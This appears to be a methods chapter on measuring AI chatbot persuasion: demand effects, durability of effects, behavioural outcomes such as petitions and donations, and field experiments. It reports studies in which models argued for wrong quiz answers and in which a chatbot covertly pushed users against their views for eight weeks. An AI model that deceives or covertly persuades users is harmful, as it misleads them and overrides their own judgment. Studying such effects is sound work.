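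Across 11 standard tasks, de Quidt and colleagues estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about 3.5 points with the standard deviation of 27 used throughout. A demand effect that large could not explain most of the 9.4-point average in *Levers*, but it could explain all of the 2.9 points in the American election experiment. The comparison is rough because the tasks came from economics experiments and involved no conversation with a chatbot.

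The disclosure experiment provides some evidence against the simplest form of this worry, that participants change their answers mainly to be helpful. Participants who read a card stating exactly which position the chatbot was meant to persuade them to support changed their answers less than the others. A wish to help should have made them change more. But some may have concluded from the card that the researchers were testing whether they could resist, and reported smaller changes for that reason. The same could be true of Orchinik and Rand's warning. Their first experiment included a decision about which of two charities should receive $100. Politeness is a less likely explanation for a change in that decision, but the researchers averaged it with four opinion questions.

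### Asking the outcome twice

Asking people for the same rating twice tempts them to stay consistent, but it may also suggest that a change is welcome. In *Levers*, participants also explained their views in writing before the chat, which may have made them more committed to their first answer.

As described earlier, Clifford and colleagues found that asking twice introduced little or no bias. The test is to compare the treatment effect among people who answered once with the effect among people who answered twice. This needs a large sample. If the city randomly assigned 400 residents to each procedure, half of them in the control group, the standard errors would be about 2.7 points for answering once and 1.6 for answering twice. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is then:

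**√(2.7² + 1.6²) ≈ 3.1 points**

The 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, so the city could find no significant difference even if asking twice had changed an 8-point effect by 4 points. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* adds that the conclusion of Clifford and colleagues rests on six experiments with convenience samples, in which many participants were experienced survey-takers. The larger replication described earlier makes the finding much more certain for ordinary survey experiments.

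In the disclosure and warning experiments, all participants gave a first rating, so a general tendency to repeat it can't explain the differences between groups. But people who have just learned that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may be especially keen to show that it failed, which they can do by repeating their first rating. Researchers could test whether the disclosure has the same effect without a first rating by adding groups that give only a final one.

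The city could do the same by asking most residents before and after the chat and a smaller number only afterwards, with some people in each group getting a persuasive chat and others a neutral one. It could also hide the question about the charge among questions on parks, schools and rubbish collection. Residents would then be less likely to guess the topic beforehand or remember their exact answer, but the longer survey might make more of them drop out.

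Taking the first rating a week earlier, in what looks like a separate survey, would make it even harder to remember. But some people wouldn't return, and news about the charge might change opinions in the meantime. Delaying the final rating instead would reduce the pressure to respond to the chatbot's last message, but would also give any real effect time to fade. The city could also describe the whole project as a survey about local life, as Gallegos and colleagues did with their public opinion survey. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the evidence and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects.

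### What deception buys and what it costs

Researchers can withhold information about an experiment from participants or tell them something false. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not tell two of their three groups what the chatbot's instructions were. Tomaino's team told people that a language model was a person, and Gallegos and colleagues told some people that a human expert had written GPT-4o's text.

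Hiding the aim and falsely telling participants that their partner is human make some experiments more realistic. A manipulative campaign wouldn't announce its aim, so researchers who always announce it can't measure how well such a campaign would work. The false statements also let researchers separate the effect of believing the partner is human from the effect of what the partner writes. If real humans wrote the replies for one group, the arguments would differ too.

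When a study conceals its purpose, people agree to something they don't fully understand. A person might be willing to chat about housing but refuse to let a machine try to change her political opinions, and the refusal would be reasonable. Debriefing gives her the facts only after it is too late to refuse the conversation, and it may not reverse a change of opinion. It also misses people who leave early. In the disclosure experiment, 20 people finished the chat but not the questions after it, so they probably never saw the debriefing at the end. The problem is most serious in covert experiments on real platforms, where people haven't agreed to take part in any study.

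Deception can also damage later research. Many of these experiments recruit from the same few online panels, and members who have learned that their "human" partner was a chatbot may doubt later researchers who tell them the truth. Researchers can partly address this by saying in the consent form that they will withhold some details until the end, and by letting participants withdraw their data once they learn those details. People can then decide whether to take part without knowing everything, though they may spend the conversation trying to guess what the researchers left out.

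## Measuring whether a change of mind lasts

People gave most of the ratings described so far a few minutes after reading or chatting. A resident who has just talked to a chatbot about the traffic charge can still recall its arguments. She may also feel it is polite to give some ground after a discussion, or be in a good mood because she enjoyed it. All of this could raise her rating that afternoon without affecting how she votes a month later.

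Walter's experiment on aid to Ukraine shows how much answers can vary within minutes. Between the chat and the second rating, participants described their favourite holiday as a distraction. In the control group, where the chatbot was instructed to reinforce people's existing views, about 16% still changed their answer on the seven-point scale. Walter notes that some people forget their first answer and others don't pay attention to the question, so he uses the control group to measure how many answers change without persuasion.

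### How a follow-up survey works

In a follow-up, researchers invite the same participants back after a set interval and repeat the original question word for word. They need to invite the control group too, because opinions can change for other reasons in the meantime.

Suppose support for the charge averages 60 among residents who had a persuasive chat about it and 50 among those who had a neutral one. During the next month, the city announces new bus routes, which makes the charge more popular with everyone. The neutral group rises to 53, while the persuaded group falls to 57, so the effect has shrunk from 10 points to 4. A researcher who re-surveyed only the persuaded group would compare its 57 with the neutral group's original 50 and conclude that 7 of the 10 points had lasted.

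The American election experiment by Lin and colleagues had no neutral group, so a follow-up with that design has to compare the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups again. The difference between them measures the combined remaining effect of the two chats. It would be the same whether the pro-Harris chat's effect had lasted while the pro-Trump chat's faded, or the reverse.

If participants recognise the follow-up, they may try to repeat their earlier answer. Walter reduced this risk by designing his follow-up so that it did not look like a continuation of the first study.

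A single follow-up can't show how an effect fades over time. If 40% of an effect remains after one month, it may be shrinking by 60% each month, which would leave 16% after two months. Or it may have fallen to 40% in the first week and then stopped shrinking.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

In the "DebunkBot" experiment mentioned at the start, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024) found an effect that hardly faded. The experiment tested the common view that evidence can't change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories, because those beliefs meet psychological needs, such as a need for certainty or control.

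In Study 1, 1,055 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, if they had one, and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept the 72% who described a conspiracy theory and believed it. A computer assigned 60% of them to three rounds of conversation with the model about their theory. The model received their evidence and rating, along with instructions to argue them out of the theory. The other 40% discussed a neutral topic with it. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

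In Study 1, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In Study 2, which repeated the experiment with small changes to the questions, the difference was 12.3 points. The widely quoted figure of about 20% is a percentage of people's starting belief, which fell by 21.4% among treated participants in Study 1 and 19.4% in Study 2. The effect was smaller among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, but still 5.8 points (0.3 to 11.4).

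Costello and colleagues contacted the Study 1 participants again after 10 days and after two months. Belief two months later differed from belief straight after the conversation by only 0.03 points, with an interval of about 2.3 points either way. Even a loss of 2.3 points would be about a seventh of the original effect. When they assumed that the 14% of participants who did not complete the follow-up had gone back to their original beliefs, the estimated effect was 12.7 points, about three quarters of the immediate effect.

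The reduction lasted, but most people still believed the theory. Only 27.4% of the treated group ended the conversation below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The psychologist Robbie Sutton makes the same point in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, and argues that the needs that drew people to the theories remain. If he is right, people might relapse or adopt other theories. The two-month result is evidence against a quick relapse. The treated group also showed no sign of switching to other theories straight after the chat, when their belief in 15 well-known ones fell by an average of 3 points, even though the conversation had dealt with only one. Neither result shows whether the needs had changed.

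In 2026 the paper's publisher issued a notice, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, about two problems. The researchers had not applied their screening rules as the paper described, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the team released a corrected version, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It has 748 participants in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2, of whom 2,044 have ratings from before and after the conversation. The original abstract gave 2,190 participants. The revised abstract still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. Costello and colleagues told the journal that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The figures above come from the 2024 version, so the exact values may change slightly.

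The immediate effect does not depend on that dataset alone. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for its report *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Other replications come from groups that include some of the original researchers:

- *Just the facts* varied features of the conversation across eight groups, with 1,297 people in all, and the effect survived most of the changes.
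- *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the experiment by Boissin, Costello and colleagues described earlier, found it again among 955 people.
- Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended it to theories with a much longer history.

A lower rating straight after a new conversation makes the immediate effect more certain, but only another follow-up can confirm that the effect lasts for two months.

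### Political opinions after a month

Political opinions seem to return towards their starting point more quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first *Levers* experiment again one month later. A conversation with GPT-4o still had between 36% and 42% of its immediate effect, depending on which of two chats they analysed. Both figures were clearly different from zero.

These conversations had an immediate effect of about 10.1 points, by the earlier calculation, so roughly 4 points would remain. That is less than the 7.2-point immediate effect of a 200-word message. A campaign that cares about opinion on election day should therefore know how quickly each format's effect fades, as well as which works better at first. If conversation moves people further but its effect fades faster, a leaflet could do equally well by the time of the vote.

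Walter also found that a positive effect remained one month after his Ukraine experiment. But he measured both the immediate and later effects against the chatbot that reinforced people's existing views, and the influence of both chatbots may have faded within the month. We therefore can't tell from the remaining difference how long the persuasive chat's effect would last compared with a neutral conversation.

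"The effect persisted" can also mean different things. In *Levers*, the effect was still greater than zero after a month, but more than half of it had faded. In the conspiracy experiment, researchers detected no decline. Readers need to know how much of the effect remained to tell these results apart.

### Calculating how much remains

Researchers usually express what remains as a share of the original effect:

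**share retained = effect at follow-up ÷ immediate effect**

Suppose the city's chat immediately raises support by 10 points. A month later, 70% of residents return, and the effect among them is 4 points. The share of the effect retained is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

This describes only the residents who returned. If those who did not return kept nothing, the average effect across everyone is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points, or 28% of the original effect. If they kept all 10 points, it is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 points, or 58%. The survey is therefore compatible with anything from 28% to 58%, and the range could be wider if some of those who stayed away became more persuaded or turned against the charge.

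The calculation also assumes that the residents who returned had initially moved by 10 points. They may have moved by only 8, while those who never came back moved by nearly 15 and raised the average to 10. The returning residents would then have kept 4 of their 8 points, or 50%. To measure how quickly an effect fades, researchers have to recalculate the immediate effect using only the people who answered the follow-up. Otherwise, the ratio compares different groups, and some of the apparent fading may be due to who returned.

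Even with the right people, the ratio is imprecise because both of its parts contain chance error. With 200 residents in each group and the correlation of 0.8 used earlier, the immediate effect has a standard error of 1.6 points. With 140 in each group at follow-up, the standard error rises to at least 1.9. It will probably be higher, because answers a month apart tend to be less closely related than answers half an hour apart. An approximate formula for the ratio is:

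**standard error of ratio ≈ ratio × √((SE of immediate effect ÷ immediate effect)² + (SE of later effect ÷ later effect)²)**

This gives a standard error of 0.4 × √((1.6 ÷ 10)² + (1.9 ÷ 4)²) ≈ 0.2, so the 95% interval runs from about zero to 80%. The true interval is somewhat narrower, because the same people supply both estimates and their errors partly cancel out. Still, a study could measure the immediate effect fairly well and provide little information about how much of it lasts. *Levers* could give more precise figures because it was so large.

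### Support for transgender rights after a week

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, faced most of these problems. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 2,877 American adults to a conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. The researchers gave the model each participant's answers to a questionnaire about moral values, such as fairness and loyalty, and instructed it to argue from the values that mattered most to that person. The model also followed the steps of deep canvassing, one of the strategies tested in *Levers*. Crabtree and colleagues cite a field experiment in which doorstep canvassers using this method reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

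The table shows the chatbot's effects straight after the conversation and one week later, with 95% intervals in brackets. The researchers adjusted these estimates for how warmly participants felt towards transgender people at the start. The last column is the ratio of the two estimates.

| Outcome | Immediately | One week later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people (0–100 scale) | 4.09 (2.49 to 5.69) | 1.62 (−0.93 to 4.16) | 39% |
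| Support for transgender rights (standard deviations) | 0.095 (0.028 to 0.162) | 0.118 (0.018 to 0.219) | 124% |
| Intention to act, such as signing a petition (standard deviations) | 0.238 (0.162 to 0.314) | 0.063 (−0.054 to 0.180) | 26% |

Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects weakened substantially within a week. The evidence for this is good for intentions, where the effect fell by 0.175, about 2.4 times the standard error of that change. For warmth, the formula above gives an interval from below zero to just over 100% for the share of the effect that remained, so participants may have kept all of it or none of it.

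The effect on support for transgender rights barely changed over the week. After weighting to correct for dropout, the estimate was 0.088 immediately and 0.087 a week later. Only the immediate estimate was statistically significant, because the sample had shrunk from 2,681 people to 1,155, which widened the interval. A result can therefore lose significance between two surveys because participants dropped out, even if the effect has not faded.

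The ratios in the table also compare different groups of people, because the immediate estimates include everyone who answered the first set of questions, whether or not they returned a week later. Without the adjustment for initial warmth, the effect on warmth was 5.19 points at first and 3.78 points a week later, which would suggest that 73% remained rather than 39%. The adjustment matters this much because, among people who returned, those who had talked to the chatbot already felt warmer towards transgender people before the experiment. This could be chance, or people who disliked the topic may have been more likely to abandon the chat.

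The dropout figures fit that explanation. During the first survey, 12.2% of the chatbot group left, compared with 1.5% of the control group, which had no chat to complete. Giving the control group a neutral chat would probably have reduced this gap, but Crabtree and colleagues wanted to compare the chatbot with doing nothing. Between the two surveys, the groups lost similar shares of their remaining participants, 57.9% and 56.0%. Counting losses at both stages, 63% of the people randomly assigned to the chatbot and 57% of those assigned to the control group were missing a week later.

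Crabtree and colleagues used Lee bounds, the method from the comparison with elite debaters, to see how much the imbalance could matter. Under the least favourable assumption, the effect on warmth was −2.0 points immediately and −5.8 points after a week. Of the main outcomes, only the immediate effect on intentions stayed above zero. The researchers don't treat these extreme cases as likely, but the follow-up data can't rule out a complete loss of the effect.

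Lee bounds correct for people who would have returned from one group but not the other, so their result applies only to people who would have returned from either. More than half of participants did not come back, and most of them would probably have stayed away whichever group they had been in. The bounds can't show how long the conversation affected these people. Researchers can only make assumptions about them. Costello and colleagues, for example, treated missing participants as having gone back to their original beliefs. With 14% missing, that assumption reduced the estimated effect by a quarter. In an experiment that lost 60% of its participants, it would remove more than half of the effect found at follow-up.

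Straight after the chat, participants felt about 4.8 points warmer if the model had argued from both of their two most important values than if it had used neither. A week later, the researchers could no longer detect this difference. They had not randomly assigned how well the arguments matched people's values, so this is only a correlation, but it raises the possibility that some techniques improve immediate ratings without producing a more lasting change. Ranking prompts or models by their immediate effects could then lead a campaign to choose the wrong ones.

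### Why conspiracy beliefs may have changed for longer

The effect in the conspiracy experiment had shrunk little or not at all after two months, whereas the effect in *Levers* had shrunk by about 60% after one month. The type of belief may explain some of this difference. A person who thinks a government staged an attack may rely on one or two pieces of evidence. If she learns that they are false, she has a lasting reason to doubt the theory. Support for a policy depends on values and many competing considerations, so one conversation may only bring some of them to mind for a while.

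Another difference is that Costello and colleagues let people name something they already believed, while *Levers* assigned them an issue. People with no settled view on their assigned issue may have been easy to persuade, and their views may have reverted just as easily.

What people heard after the experiment could also affect whether the change lasted. Someone who stops believing that the moon landing was staged is unlikely to meet a detailed defence of that belief in the following weeks. Crabtree and colleagues ran their study around the American election in November 2024, when transgender rights were a prominent subject, so their participants probably encountered opposing messages within days.

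None of these experiments varied only the type of belief, and they also differed from one another in model, sample and dropout. Researchers could test the first explanation by having the same model argue against a false factual claim with some participants and for a policy with others, then following up with both groups on the same date.

### Persistence, resistance and repetition

A follow-up after one conversation measures **persistence**, how much of the effect remains when the researchers do nothing more. It can't measure **resistance**, how much of the effect would survive a deliberate attempt to reverse it, because the researchers don't know which participants heard opposing arguments in the meantime or how strong those arguments were. An opinion could last for months unchallenged and still disappear after one good counter-argument, which matters in an election because the other side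 will also campaign.

One follow-up also can't show the effect of **repeated exposure**. People who use a chatbot every day might hear the same view many times. Each conversation could restore an effect that had faded since the last one, or people could tire of the subject and stop listening. Most survey experiments consist of a single session, though a field experiment described later ran for eight weeks.

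Some evidence suggests that short reminders help. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that reminders about the accuracy of information people had seen corrected made the effects of the corrections last significantly longer. The study also experimentally assigned the delay before the final measurement, which avoids a problem with surveying the same people several times. In the conspiracy experiment, for instance, the 10-day survey showed participants their theory again, which may have reminded them of the conversation and helped the effect last until the two-month survey.

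New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes later experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about either the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The researchers assigned them to a chatbot, a sheet of 15 facts or an unrelated chat about cats and dogs. The results suggest another kind of lasting effect, in which one conversation might make people less likely to believe conspiracy theories about future events. This is close to resistance, but testing resistance in the sense used here would require someone to argue for the original theory again.

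The city could test persistence, resistance and repetition in one experiment. It would first assign residents to a persuasive or a neutral chat. Two weeks later, it would randomly assign everyone who returned to a second chat that was neutral, argued against the charge or argued for it. It would run a final survey two weeks after that. The table shows invented results for average support.

| Second chat | First chat neutral | First chat persuasive | Difference |
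|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| Against the charge | 45 | 46 | 1 |
| For the charge | 58 | 60 | 2 |

The top row measures persistence. A month after the first chat, 4 points of the original effect remain. The middle row measures resistance among people who also heard the case against the charge. Only 1 point remains for them, so the counter-argument removed three quarters of the effect that would otherwise have lasted. This row also needs a group that had a neutral first chat, because the opposing chat lowers everyone's support. Without that group, a researcher would see support fall from 54 to 46 and could not tell how much of the original persuasion had survived.

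The bottom row shows the effect of repetition. A persuasive chat raises support by 6 points, from 54 to 60, among residents who had already had one, and by 8 points, from 50 to 58, among those who had not. The second chat may add less because residents had already heard some of the arguments.

The city could also randomly assign each resident to take the final survey either two weeks or two months after the second chat. Because each resident would answer only once, the city could measure how quickly the effects fade without an earlier survey that might act as a reminder.

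This design needs many more people than a single chat with one follow-up. To test whether a counter-argument reduces the remaining effect, the city has to compare two differences, each with its own chance error. Detecting a 3-point gap between them takes about 920 people per group, twice the 460 needed to detect a simple 3-point effect. Six groups would require about 5,500 residents at the final survey. If 70% of those who start reach that survey, the city has to recruit nearly 7,900, and more if it splits the groups between two final dates.

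## Measuring behaviour instead of stated opinion

Most of the experiments described so far end with a rating. A campaign for the traffic charge needs signatures, money and votes, and a resident can raise her rating of the charge without giving any of these. Researchers can get closer to measuring such acts by choosing outcomes that require participants to give something up.

| Outcome | Example for the traffic charge | Cost to the resident |
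|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | She rates her support from 0 to 100 | Almost none |
| Stated intention | She says she will sign a petition | None until the time comes to sign |
| Hypothetical choice | She divides an imaginary budget between buses and roads | Some thought, because more for one means less for the other |
| Choice with money at stake | She gives part of her study bonus to the campaign | Money she could have kept |
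| Observed act | She signs the real petition | Time, and her name on a campaign's mailing list |

The order is approximate, since a signature can cost less than a donation.

At each step down the table, residents have new reasons not to act. For example, a resident may support the charge but not want emails from the campaign. Persuasion may also change some people's opinions and other people's actions. Suppose half of residents support the charge and half oppose it. Without persuasion, 10% of supporters and no opponents would sign the petition.

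One chatbot supplies facts, which raise support by 14 points among opponents and 2 among supporters, or 8 points on average. Opponents still won't sign, and the share of supporters who sign rises only to 14%, a gain of 2 percentage points across all residents. A second chatbot explains how to sign and asks people to do it today. It raises support by 2 points among supporters and not at all among opponents, or 1 point on average. But 40% of supporters now sign, a gain of 15 percentage points across all residents. The second chatbot gets many more signatures even though it changes opinions less.

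### A quiz with correct answers

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) put money at stake in a quiz. They recruited 1,242 Americans as quiz takers or persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, on general knowledge or on events in the next two weeks. Some quiz takers worked alone. Others discussed every question with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one.

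| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the correct answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the truth, and harmed them more when it didn't. An opinion scale can't show this, because researchers have no agreed way to judge whether someone is better off at 58 than at 50.

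Because each question has a correct answer, researchers can also separate persuasion from what people already knew. When Claude argued for the correct answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time, but most of them would have chosen it anyway. The persuasion rate described earlier accounts for this. When Claude argued for the correct answer, it corrected about 41% (12.2 ÷ 29.8) of the answers that would have been wrong. When it argued for a wrong answer, it changed about 22% (15.1 ÷ 70.2) of the answers that would have been right. Deception looks more powerful than truth in the raw changes mainly because more answers would have been right than wrong without Claude.

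Participants who know the answer to a question can also notice when a persuader is arguing for a wrong one. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about 1 point per question. As the questions went on, people became less likely to follow Claude only when it argued for wrong answers. They followed it 60.5% of the time after a question on which they had stayed confident of the correct answer despite its arguments, compared with 72.6% otherwise. No similar gap appeared with human persuaders, which suggests that the difference isn't just due to knowledgeable people being harder to persuade.

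Schoenegger and colleagues paid £10 bonuses to only the 50 most accurate of about 700 quiz takers who had a persuader, so someone who expected an average score had little financial incentive to get one more answer right. People working alone could move on from a question after 20 seconds, while those with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes on it. If extra time improves accuracy, the comparison with the solo group overstates the benefit of truthful persuasion and understates the harm of deception. Neither problem much affects the comparison between Claude and the human persuaders.

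In a follow-up with 559 people, another model, DeepSeek v3, lowered quiz accuracy by 17.5 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers. The follow-up quiz replaced the forecasts with questions on personal finance and conspiracy theories. The follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so it is weaker evidence about whether models are more persuasive than people.

### Signing real petitions

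*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured acts with consequences outside the survey. Its two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. A computer assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, the voting system or the treatment of pigs. Participants then chatted with either a model instructed to persuade them to sign or one that discussed a neutral topic such as recycling.

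The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Afterwards, people who wanted to sign had to open the petition page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The first experiment also had three other behavioural outcomes.

| Outcome in the first experiment | Effect of the persuasive chat |
|---|---|
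| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points |
| Leaving money raised in the study with the petition's sponsor instead of switching it to another charity | +11.3 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated to the sponsor | +4.9 percentage points (about 8p) |
| Clicks on a tedious task that raised 3p each, up to 100 clicks | +2.3 clicks |

The effects were smallest where participants had to give up their own money or make an effort, which fits the ranking of actions by how much they demand. The result for clicking is also the least robust, because it was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. In the second experiment, the persuasive chats raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points.

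These are large effects for a short chat, but the control group talked about something else. The figures therefore include whatever effect a short written appeal would have had, and the experiments can't show how much of the gain required a conversation.

### Whether a change in attitude predicted action

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured support for each petition before and after the chat, which let them test whether the conditions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. They found no sign of this. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

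These correlations are imprecise because there are so few conditions. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. Chance error in each condition's estimates would also pull the correlations towards zero.

The comparison between prompts is better evidence, because the computer assigned them at random. In the first experiment, prompts telling the model to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts. But the two kinds of prompt raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, the information strategy was among the best of the eight at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures.

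The most effective strategy for signatures let the model combine all the others, and raised signing by 23.7 percentage points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, leading them through a series of small commitments by 20.6, and the information strategy by 16.2. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information drives attitudes but not behaviour. This goes a little too far, since even their least effective strategy for signatures had a large effect. The results support the narrower claim that the best prompt for changing opinions need not be the best one for getting people to act.

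The difference may come from who responded. In exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already supported it. Political scientists call the second effect **mobilisation**: getting sympathisers to act rather than winning over opponents, as the second chatbot in the traffic-charge example does. An experiment that measured only attitudes would largely miss this effect, because committed supporters have little reason to change their ratings.

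These results do not make attitudes irrelevant to action. The correlations compare prompts and models, not individuals, and the results by prior support suggest that people's existing views affected who responded to a request to sign. But the findings call into question the assumption that ranking models or prompts by how far they shift opinions also ranks them by their effect on behaviour. The *Levers* finding that facts work best, for example, may not apply to behaviour.

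### Donations to Save the Children

In their comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes in the first three studies and real donations in the last, Study 4. Each persuadee in Study 4 talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers or, in the control group, to an AI about a non-political topic. She could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest.

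The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

In the first version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2p compared with the control group (95% interval 11.3p to 23.1p), and the canvassers raised it by 6.4p (0.0p to 12.8p). The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 10.8p (6.4p to 15.1p). Only 3.5% of people left before the outcome was measured, with no sign that the rate depended on whom they had talked to.

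The abstract describes the AI as "nearly 3x more effective" than the canvassers, based on the ratio of the two effects (17.2 ÷ 6.4 ≈ 2.7). This ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' interval starts at zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give a very large result. The intervals are compatible with any ratio from about 1.6 upwards. The difference in pence is a better summary, and it clearly favours the AI.

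The ratio also applies only to the extra money given beyond the control group's average. If that average had been 40p, an invented figure, the average donation would have been 57.2p with the AI and 46.4p with the canvassers. The AI would then have collected about 23% more per person than the canvassers, although its persuasive effect was 2.7 times as large.

Persuadees also rated the AI higher on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including six that its instructions didn't mention. The researchers take this as a sign that it did better across a broad range of techniques. But people who liked their partner, or had just given away most of a pound, may have rated everything about the conversation more highly, so these ratings are much weaker evidence than the donations.

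### What these measures still miss

Participants could donate only small sums, which they had received minutes earlier for taking part. Giving away 50p of a bonus may feel different from setting up a monthly payment out of wages. The petition experiments varied the bonus from 50p to £4. With the larger bonuses of £2 and £4, the persuasive chats raised donations by about 12p, or 4% of the average amount available. This is close to the 4.9% across all bonuses, so the effect did not disappear with larger bonuses, although £4 is still a small sum.

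The acts also took place inside the survey, straight after the conversation, so participants didn't have to remember the petition, find the page or put off something else to sign it. Some may have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to, although having to give a real name and email address makes this less likely than with a rating. The researchers did not store those details, so they could count signatures but not follow what signers did next.

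Self-reports avoid the timing problem because researchers can ask weeks later what people have done, but people can again claim to have done something they haven't. Doudkin and colleagues, for example, relied on people's own accounts of their plastic use. If everyone overstates good habits equally, the error cancels out when the groups are compared. But people may also learn from a persuasive chat which answer sounds good, and the treated group would then report better habits even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

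The American election experiment by Lin and colleagues measured which candidate people said they would support, but some of them may not have voted or may have changed their minds again. Where official records show who voted, researchers can check whether a chatbot changed turnout, but the secret ballot prevents them from seeing how each person voted. To measure a chatbot's effect on vote choice, they could randomly assign whole districts to receive it or not, then compare the counted votes.

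### What a stronger measure would look like

The city could randomly assign residents to a persuasive or a neutral chat and not mention a petition at the end of either. A week later, the council would send everyone in both groups, including those who had abandoned the chat, a personal link to its official consultation on the charge. Residents could respond for or against, and the city would use the council's records of their responses to measure the outcome, including whether the chatbot had also provoked opponents into acting.

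The act would then take place outside the survey and require some effort. To add a financial cost, the city could ask residents to buy a bus pass with their own money. It should still ask for a rating right after the chat, to learn whether the chatbot that changes opinions most also produces the most responses.

Such a study would need far more people, because few residents answer letters from the council. If 2% of the neutral group and 3% of the persuaded group responded in favour, the formula used earlier gives about 3,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of people who sign inside a survey would take fewer than 100 per group.

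## Experiments outside the survey setting

Few residents would answer a council letter about the traffic charge, and probably fewer would choose to spend ten minutes discussing it with a chatbot. In a survey experiment, the researcher pays participants, picks the topic and starts the conversation, so nearly everyone assigned to the chatbot encounters its arguments. Researchers call this **forced exposure**. Outside survey experiments, people decide for themselves whether to start a conversation, what to discuss and when to stop, which is **self-selection**.

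Self-selection reduces the number of people a chatbot reaches and changes which people it reaches. Residents who choose to chat about the charge may be undecided and curious, or firm supporters who enjoy the subject. A survey experiment averages the effect over both groups and many people who would never have started the chat, so its estimate could be too high or too low for those who would.

The setting can also affect people during the conversation. Someone who knows that the chat is part of a scientific study may see the chatbot as more neutral than a campaign's, according to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*.

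People ask chatbots political questions without being paid to. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a research centre at Princeton University, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the wording of the question. It also reports a preliminary audit from the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. In the audit, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same questions in their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. ChatGPT recommended a candidate or party outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. With memory on, answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party (by 0.10 standard deviations).

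Nobody had told ChatGPT to persuade in these chats, and the slight slant favoured what users already believed, whereas most of the experiments described so far had a model argue against the participant's view.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

A company that runs a popular chatbot could give it such instructions without telling users. In PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, Jillian Fisher, who has studied politically biased chatbots, asks what years of use might do if a few minutes already have a strong effect. Kalla (2026) tested a shorter version of this scenario in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment with 3,160 participants.

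A computer randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, this chatbot argued against the user's earlier view of it without revealing its aim. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes/no question about the policy |
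|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

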